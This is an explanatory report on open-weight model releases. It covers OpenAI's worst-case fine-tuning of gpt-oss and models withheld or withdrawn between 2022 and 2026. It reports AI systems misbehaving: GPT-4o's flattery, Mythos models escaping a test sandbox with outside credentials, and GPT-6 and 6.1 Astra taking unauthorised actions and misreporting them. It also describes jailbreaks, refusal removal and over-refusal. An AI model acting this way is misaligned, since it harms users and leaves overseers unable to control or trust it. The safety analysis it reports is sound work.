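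In its announcement, OpenAI recommended the downloadable models to developers who wanted to customise a model and run it themselves, and its API to those who wanted images, built-in tools and easy integration. OpenAI could not otherwise have served many customers in the first group, such as companies that cannot send data off their premises. Its early partners included the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake.

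### Fine-tuning the model for the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous it could become if a skilled attacker modified it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly tested only the version they were about to publish. Meta, for example, had measured Llama 3.1's hacking ability without fine-tuning it for hacking.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools on a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b. Training the model to stop refusing unsafe requests cut refusals to almost zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to be as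 capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and OpenAI released neither.

OpenAI's researchers measured the results against the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it would give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The researchers compared the biology version of gpt-oss with a copy of o3 that did not refuse requests, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. They also compared it with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

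| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Behind | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Long questions about biological threats | Behind | Level with all three |
| Fixing mistakes in unpublished procedures | Behind | Clearly ahead of all three |

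Every model did worse than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But on the long questions about threats, the fine-tuned model beat the expert score of about 20%, while the version OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and improving the model's use of web search. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned models did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web search.

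Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. On professional-level competition puzzles, the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed slightly behind o3. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints on five simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together. The fine-tuned model often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. These failures were reassuring in August 2025, but developers were working hard to remove the same weaknesses from all their models.

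Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, but would not substantially advance it. They did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. They therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens their conclusion.

OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss was in absolute terms is less certain. OpenAI acknowledged that it had limited training data and gave the model fairly simple software to work with, so a real attacker might get more dangerous performance from the model. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for dangerous work, so their scores may overstate or understate how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

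The study also suggested that filtering the training data had done little to limit gpt-oss's biology capabilities. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets, which it had not reduced for o4-mini. Yet the two models did about equally well on biology once both had stopped refusing. Bengio and colleagues' report cites work in which removing hazardous data was a strong defence against hostile fine-tuning, so OpenAI's partial reduction may have been too mild.

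### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to critique the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For instance, it added training examples about fixing laboratory procedures, and it created the test based on unpublished procedures because the published ones might have been in the models' training data.

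OpenAI also listed the three urgent recommendations it had rejected. It declined to repeat every test with more elaborate software around the model, because it expected little gain. It kept ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in published procedures, although one reviewer wanted to drop it. And it did not compare how often open and closed models refused, arguing that its closed models rarely refused the harmless substitute questions.

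METR, which had made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account in October 2025. It said that reviewers could suggest only changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and that OpenAI did not ask them whether it should release the weights. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of its six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the other. It also wrote that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, though METR's own table adds up to eight.

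OpenAI partly addressed METR's most important recommendation, which was to say what results would make it classify a model as High. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a great deal seemed to depend on that one test. An earlier version of it had overestimated the models' performance until OpenAI corrected it. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore check much of the evidence that gpt-oss was below High, but not the thresholds OpenAI used.

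The review was not fully independent either. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it had removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft. Even with these limits, OpenAI disclosed more about its testing than Meta had about its biological tests of Llama 3.1.

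Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for testing the model by fine-tuning it and for saying which advice it had rejected. He also pointed out that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models, had not kept the promise, and had then quietly withdrawn it.

### Is it safe to publish a model that adds little?

OpenAI effectively applied two rules. A model must stay below the High capability threshold even after hostile fine-tuning, and it must not add much to the dangerous capabilities of models people can already download. The second rule is based on marginal risk, because if an attacker can get nearly the same help from Kimi K2, withholding gpt-oss protects hardly anyone and deprives other people of a useful model.

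Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the known weakness of marginal risk, which is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, a score of 60 would be dangerous, and developers consider a gain of 4 points too small to matter. Five successive releases that each gained 4 points would reach 60, even though each one was defensible on its own.

The baseline against which OpenAI judged gpt-oss rose while it was preparing the release. It first compared the model mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss was generally better. In July, while OpenAI was delaying the release to run safety tests, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so the same model now added less to the capabilities already available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's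 GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, described the process as a ratchet that others could now repeat with gpt-oss as part of the baseline.

He still thought OpenAI's two rules were reasonable to follow, because Chinese developers would publish their models regardless of what OpenAI did. If that is right, OpenAI could not have stopped the ratchet by withholding gpt-oss. The first rule keeps a developer from following its rivals to a dangerous level, because a model above High fails it no matter how many similar models are already public. The secrecy of OpenAI's threshold is therefore a bigger problem than it first appears, since the rule protects outsiders much less if the company can move the threshold privately.

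Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated about a 25% chance that people would later decide gpt-oss-120b had met OpenAI's definition of High, even though the model had been tested unusually thoroughly. He still thought releasing it made the world safer overall.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up about 500 GB even at 4 bits, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip and uses about a sixth as many parameters per token as Kimi K2. One model can therefore be usable by many more people than another with the same biology score. This matters more for someone working alone than for a wealthy attacker, who can rent a server. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of use among the factors they had not measured.

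Mowshowitz was more worried about competition than about attackers. He expected Chinese companies to train on the models' visible reasoning and narrow the gap with American developers. Unlike OpenAI's API terms, the Apache 2.0 license did not forbid this. His prediction is hard to test because Chinese developers already led in open weights before August 2025, so their later progress would not be evidence that they had learned much from gpt-oss.

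### What happened after the release

Many early users complained that the models refused too much. One user could not get gpt-oss to recognise the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise" because it repeatedly avoided quoting the song and suggested others instead. Some refusals resulted from OpenAI's attempt to make the published version hard to misuse, but within days users were posting ways to get around them without any fine-tuning.

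Businesses had a related problem, because customers may try to override the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. In one of OpenAI's tests of this, gpt-oss-120b followed its instructions 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI suggested that developers could fine-tune the models to resist such attempts. Open weights make this possible, but developers would have to do work that an API provider would otherwise do.

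The models also invented facts. On SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, and left only about 5% unanswered. The smaller model was wrong on 91.4%, and o4-mini on 75.0%. OpenAI explained that small models contain less knowledge about the world and that web search reduces such errors. But a hospital that runs gpt-oss on its own machines to protect patients' records may also keep those machines offline, where the model can't search the web.

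OpenAI announced a $500,000 prize fund for people who found new safety problems in the models, and promised to publish a report and a set of test questions based on the results. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of both models fine-tuned to moderate content. A website can give the model its written rules and a user's post, and the model decides whether the post breaks the rules and explains its reasoning. Most moderation programs learn a fixed set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules requires retraining. The safeguard models give companies that host open-weight models a version of the filtering that OpenAI applies on its own servers.

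OpenAI has been slow to publish a successor to gpt-oss. It lists GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper GPT-6 models among its releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, but no open-weight model. By October 2026, Nathan Lambert considered Meta's Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin.

OpenAI's own rules may make a successor to gpt-oss harder to release. In July 2025, shortly before it published gpt-oss, the company began treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A new open model would have to stay below that level after hostile fine-tuning, even as OpenAI's closed models and its rivals' open models kept improving. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if AI kept improving at a similar pace. They wrote that developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely, such as ways to stop users from training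 a model for particular tasks.

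## Models withheld, withdrawn or shelved on safety grounds, 2022–2026

OpenAI lost little by delaying gpt-oss in July 2025 because nobody outside the company had the weights. Other developers have withheld or withdrawn models at different stages, with different consequences. A company that keeps a model entirely in-house loses sales and the chance for outsiders to find faults, and everyone else has to take its reasons on trust. Giving the model to a few chosen users allows some outside testing, but the company then decides who gets a head start. Withdrawing a model after release breaks whatever customers have built on it, and copies may survive.

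The stated reasons need checking case by case, because a developer looks better saying a model is too dangerous to release than admitting it isn't good enough. Meta reportedly never released Behemoth because of its weak performance.

| Model | What the developer did | Start | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | Kept it from the public | May 2021 | 22 months |
| Galactica (Meta) | Took the demo offline, left the weights up | November 2022 | The demo never returned |
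| WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | Deleted the weights from its page | April 2024 | Microsoft never republished them |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Restored the previous version | April 2025 | The update never returned |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Gave it to selected partners only | April 2026 | Two months until a public version with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Suspended it on a US government order | June 2026 | 19 days |
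| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Delayed it, then limited its hacking functions | August 2026 | Under a month for the delay; the limits outlasted it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Cancelled the release | September 2026 | A successor came out seven weeks later |

### Google's LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, in May 2021 but did not let the public use it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built the 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot that Google kept private in 2020, wanted to release a chatbot to the public. Executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

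LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that he believed it was sentient. Google fired him the following month. In August the company let small groups of Americans try the model in an app that limited them to a few activities, such as a conversation about dogs.

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that such models made things up and that a mistake would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, and in March it began admitting users from a waiting list in the United States and Britain.

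Bard's first advertisement showed the fault Dean had described. The chatbot gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. But Dean was describing a risk to Google at least as much as one to the public. A chatbot that answers questions directly also threatened the advertising Google sells beside its search results. Google held LaMDA back for 18 months, then released a chatbot with the same weakness less than four months after a rival's success. The safety concern may have been sincere, but it prevailed only while Google had little to lose by waiting.

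### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta published Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and similar texts, along with a public demo. Meta advertised it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Scientists soon showed that it produced fluent nonsense with invented references, including an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, describing this as a pause. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people had misused the demo for fun.

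Meta closed the Galactica demo but left the weights online for researchers. The closure protected casual users, who were the most likely to believe a false article, but did not stop someone with the right hardware from mass-producing fake papers. Meta was not selling Galactica, so the withdrawal probably had more to do with embarrassment than revenue. ChatGPT, which came out two weeks later, also invented references, but OpenAI had not presented it as a scientific tool.

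### WizardLM-2 and the copies Microsoft could not delete

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, three models fine-tuned from other developers' open-weight models. They built the largest on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and claimed that, in their own comparison, people liked its answers almost as much as GPT-4's.

The weights disappeared from the team's Hugging Face page within about a day. The researchers apologised and said they had accidentally skipped required toxicity testing, which measures how often a model produces abusive text. They promised to complete the test quickly and republish the models, but never did.

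By the time Microsoft deleted the models, other people had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded copies under their own names. Microsoft had released the largest model under the Apache 2.0 license, which allowed this and could not be revoked. Hosting companies continued to sell access to it. The deletion mainly affected cautious businesses that wanted an official source. Everyone else could still use the model, but without test results or a developer who would correct its faults.

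Some users suspected that Microsoft removed the model because it was too good to give away, perhaps because it competed with models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions. The missed test explains the removal well enough, and deleting one page would have done little to protect OpenAI once copies had spread. But the test was short, so missing it doesn't explain why Microsoft never released the model again. Microsoft may have decided that the team should not publish such models at all, but it has not said so.

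### The flattering GPT-4o

A year later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and endorsed almost anything they proposed, including harmful decisions about their health. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and free users had it by the next day. Unlike Microsoft, which could only delete one page, OpenAI controlled the only copy of its model, so none of ChatGPT's about 500 million weekly users had to install anything or could keep the faulty version.

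OpenAI traced the fault to a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened others that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a sample of users preferred it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

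Commercial motives explain OpenAI's mistake better than its reversal. The company had relied on a measure of what pleased its users, then withdrew a version that did well on that measure, though bad publicity made the decision easier. Many people remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, their complaints led the company to restore it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

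### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of its tests of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, without making the model generally available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never done this before. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in existing software, and Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capabilities. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations including Amazon Web Services that would use the model to strengthen software against attack.

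To end the restriction, Anthropic said it would develop safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs, test them on a less capable Opus model, and eventually offer models of this class widely. Willison, who had no access to the model, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had believed that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

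The short interval invites the suspicion OpenAI faced over GPT-2, that the warning was advertising. Restricting a model to selected organisations attracts attention, and some of those organisations are large customers. But Anthropic followed the plan it had announced, and it says it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It also kept the less guarded version restricted after June, when it could have sold that version to anyone.

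### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order, issued under export control powers, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off everyone to be sure of complying. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately.

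The cause was a government order, to which Anthropic objected. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, who had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so Anthropic had to infer the reason from a demonstration and from what officials told it.

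Anthropic reported on 30 June that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other researchers could check its claim by running the same test.

The company also argued that officials had misunderstood its safeguards. Classifiers screen what users ask and what Fable 5 writes, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak may get a request through this safety margin and unlock only routine work that defenders do every day. A universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of attacks. Anthropic said that nobody had found one for Fable 5, though it thought somebody eventually would. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google,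 it began drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak on four things:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily people can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department could reimpose the controls.

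Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless programming requests, and Anthropic sent blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The benchmarking group BridgeMind claimed that Fable 5's score for fixing faulty code had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, though nobody had verified the result.

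Anthropic gained nothing commercially from losing its best product for 19 days. Some critics suspected the government's motives instead, and European lawmakers called its power to cut off access a "kill switch". The government was probably not favouring a rival, because OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at its request, and Sam Altman said the process was not optimal. Officials seem to have been improvising. On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

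Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A government can shut off a hosted model in an afternoon because the developer controls access to it, which is also why OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in a few days. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the order could have stopped further official downloads but not the use of existing copies.

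Since then Anthropic has loosened both kinds of restriction. In November it released Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes for security and biology researchers. When Anthropic tested whether the models would break out of a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. On 30 November Anthropic extended access to verified security staff in the US public sector, according to its announcement, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders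 can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. On the 7th, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, one step above High. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.

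A few weeks earlier, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons to strengthen the company's controls. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model two days later.

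OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but initially let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. Selected organisations received the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI warned that its monitoring might pause ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security, and that tasks running through the API would stop.

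In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the rest. A customer who held the weights could have switched off both safeguards.

OpenAI also called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best kept to what people had authorised it to do. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

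The limits lost OpenAI some sales and customer goodwill, so safety is unlikely to have been a pretext for a business decision. It is easier to suspect that business pressure shortened the delay, because OpenAI alone judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra less than a month after raising the alarm.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to complete long tasks with little supervision. In internal tests, the model sometimes took actions that users had not authorised, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

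Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI had tried to fix what it called laziness, a tendency to give up on hard tasks. The new model was more persistent, but a persistent agent is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

OpenAI had reasons to want credit for caution that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing models without outside safety checks. Altman had recently called for slower development. But OpenAI cancelled a flagship product the day before its developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, and made the unflattering admission that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

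The two motives are hard to separate because the fault was also bad for business. Companies do not want to pay for software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The stated reason is credible, but the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous to outsiders but satisfied its customers.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI again rated the new model Critical for hacking and tightened its filters. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that was rated High for its ability to speed up AI development.

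## Whether one open release caused the next

Many of the developers who published weights seem to have been reacting to rivals. In a popular account of open models, each release led to the next. The LLaMA leak prompted Meta to give Llama 2 a commercial licence, Llama 2 inspired Mistral, DeepSeek followed both companies' example, and DeepSeek's success forced OpenAI to publish gpt-oss. Journalists sometimes state these links as fact. Exame's *Reflection AI levanta US$ 2 bilhões para desafiar a China* (2025), for example, attributes OpenAI's open models to the success of Chinese ones.

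The order of events proves little, because releases came so often that each one followed closely on some other. A claim that one release caused another is stronger if it meets three conditions:

- The developer, or somebody who took part in the decision, said that it was a response to the earlier release.
- The dates leave enough time. Training a large model takes months, but a company can change a price or a licence in days.
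- The developer had no earlier reason that would have led to the same decision anyway.

| Claimed link | Stated motive | Dates | Earlier reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak → Llama 2 | None; Zuckerberg gave business reasons | Too late for the model, in training since January 2023, but in time for the licence | Meta already planned more releases | Plausible for the licence only |
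| Llama 2 → Mistral 7B | None | Too late, as Mistral had announced plans for open models by June 2023 | The founders feared that a few companies would control AI | Fails on dates |
| Llama and Mistral → DeepSeek | None; Liang cited culture and recruitment | In time | The same | Weak |
| DeepSeek → Kimi K2 | Partial; an engineer said a closed K2 would have got little attention | In time | None known; Moonshot had kept its main models private | Plausible |
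| DeepSeek R1 → gpt-oss | Partial; Altman's "wrong side of history" remark | In time | Businesses wanted models they could adapt | Well supported as one cause of several |

Some weak links look stronger than they are because one model helped people build the next. Two of Mistral's founders had worked on LLaMA, and DeepSeek's early models copied much of its design. That made the later models easier to train but doesn't explain why Mistral and DeepSeek released them openly. A rival's success can also push a company toward closed releases. DeepSeek alarmed Meta's engineers in early 2025, and Meta's first flagship after Llama 4 was closed.

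The evidence also varies with the kind of effect. Price lists and licences are public, so outsiders can see which companies changed them and when, but companies usually decide in private whether to publish at all.

### The price cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek released V2 on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. Within about two weeks, China's largest technology companies were selling models for less than that or giving them away.

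| Date | Company and model | Price before (yuan per million input tokens) | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek, V2 | New model | 1 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | New model | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Paid | Free |
| 22 May | Tencent, Hunyuan-Lite | Paid | Free |

Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War* dates the first cuts to 6 May and names DeepSeek's parent company among those that moved early, so DeepSeek may well have started the price war. Competitors' prices were a more immediate cause of the later cuts. Alibaba undercut ByteDance six days after Doubao's price appeared, and Baidu answered Alibaba within four hours, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Fortune (2024) presented Alibaba's cut as a response to ByteDance, whose price was 99.3% below what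 Alibaba charged for Qwen 2.5-Max. Alibaba and Baidu also had reason to cut prices because they were competing for cloud customers, and BusinessLIVE (2024) described the cuts as part of a price war in cloud computing.

The episode is poor evidence that open weights lower prices. Rivals were matching API prices, and they reacted just as fast to Doubao, a closed model, as to DeepSeek-V2, which anyone could download.

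DeepSeek's release of V4 put pressure on prices again in 2026. Xiaomi then cut the API price of its MiMo-V2.5 model by up to 99%, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*. But price cuts can be temporary. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its own output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded.

### Gemma

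Google released Gemma, two text-only models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 21 February 2024. Google had kept its Gemini models closed. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, took the release as an admission that open models might be winning. Gemma came seven months after Llama 2 and five months after Mistral 7B, so Google had enough time to train models this small after either release. However, a Google memo leaked in 2023 had already proposed publishing some small models.

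Tris Warkentin, a product director at Google DeepMind, told Kahn that the company was responding to programmers, who used open models for much of their work and paid for closed ones only when they needed something extra, such as a description of an image. Moving data between cloud companies causes delays and errors, so Google hoped that programmers who could get both kinds of model from Google would build their whole application on its cloud.

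Google was therefore reacting to how people used existing open models, though Warkentin didn't single out Llama 2 or any other release. Google had also released the weights of language models years earlier, including BERT and T5, which its paper *Gemma* lists. The link from earlier open models to Gemma is well supported, but a link from one particular model is only plausible.

Google's licence shows the influence of a rival more clearly. Llama 2's terms excluded Meta's largest competitors, whereas Google let organisations of any size use Gemma commercially and drew attention to the difference. Gemma's terms still banned harmful uses. In *Gemma*, Willison (2024) objected to a clause telling users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version", because people often run their own copy of a model so that nobody else can change it. He later found that similar clauses were not uncommon.

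Competition for users helped loosen licences elsewhere. TII dropped Falcon's royalty in 2023 after users objected, and DeepSeek moved from its own licence to MIT. But Moonshot, Mistral and Meta added new commercial restrictions in 2026. Lambert explains that developers use such limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn from their models.

### Grok-1 and Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its original mission for profit. OpenAI responded by publishing emails in which he supported creating a for-profit company. On 11 March he announced that his AI company, xAI, would "open source" its chatbot Grok that week (Kaur and Sriram, 2024, *Elon Musk takes another swing at OpenAI, makes xAI's Grok chatbot open-source*).

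xAI published the weights of Grok-1 six days later under Apache 2.0. The model has 314 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them for each token. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes it as a raw base model, with no fine-tuning for conversation, so people did not get the chatbot that X subscribers were using. It was a 318 GB download and needed about as much memory to run.

xAI had finished the main training in October 2023, so the suit cannot have caused Grok-1 to exist. It could have caused its publication, which took days. Musk was attacking OpenAI for closing its models while charging for access to his own, and publishing Grok-1 removed the inconsistency. However, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman the previous November that he was "biassed towards open sourcing", according to Analytics India Magazine, and neither his announcement nor xAI's release post gave the suit as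 a reason. The suit probably affected the timing. Nothing suggests that Llama 2 or Mistral's models did.

Musk's preference for openness did not extend to xAI's newest models. In August 2025 the company published Grok 2.5, which he called its best model of the previous year, under a licence that one engineer said had "some anti-competitive terms". He promised to publish Grok 3 in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

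Musk withdrew the first suit in June 2024 and filed a similar one in federal court that August. In May 2026 a jury took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal.

### Baidu's change of mind

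Baidu is the best-documented case of one company's release changing another's decision to publish, because its chief executive, Robin Li, gave his reasons both before and after the change. He told staff in April 2024 that Baidu had argued intensely a year earlier about whether to open its Ernie model. He said the company decided against it because others would certainly publish their models, so one more would make little difference, and because Baidu would have to pay to maintain a separate open version.

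Li also thought closed models would stay ahead because they earned the money to pay for computing power and talent. He rejected the comparison with Linux that Zuckerberg would make three months later. As quoted in Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li*, he argued that outsiders cannot see why a model's parameters have the values they do, which makes it hard for many people to improve it together.

DeepSeek-V2 and the price war did not change his view. In July 2024 he called open models an "intellectual tax", according to Zhang (2025). That September he told staff that open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost.

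In mid-February 2025, less than four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu said it would open its next model, Ernie 4.5. Sriram and Mo report in *China’s Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move* that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors on 18 February that the decision came partly from DeepSeek's success. "One thing we learned from DeepSeek is that open-sourcing can greatly help adoption," he said. He expected people to try an open model out of curiosity.

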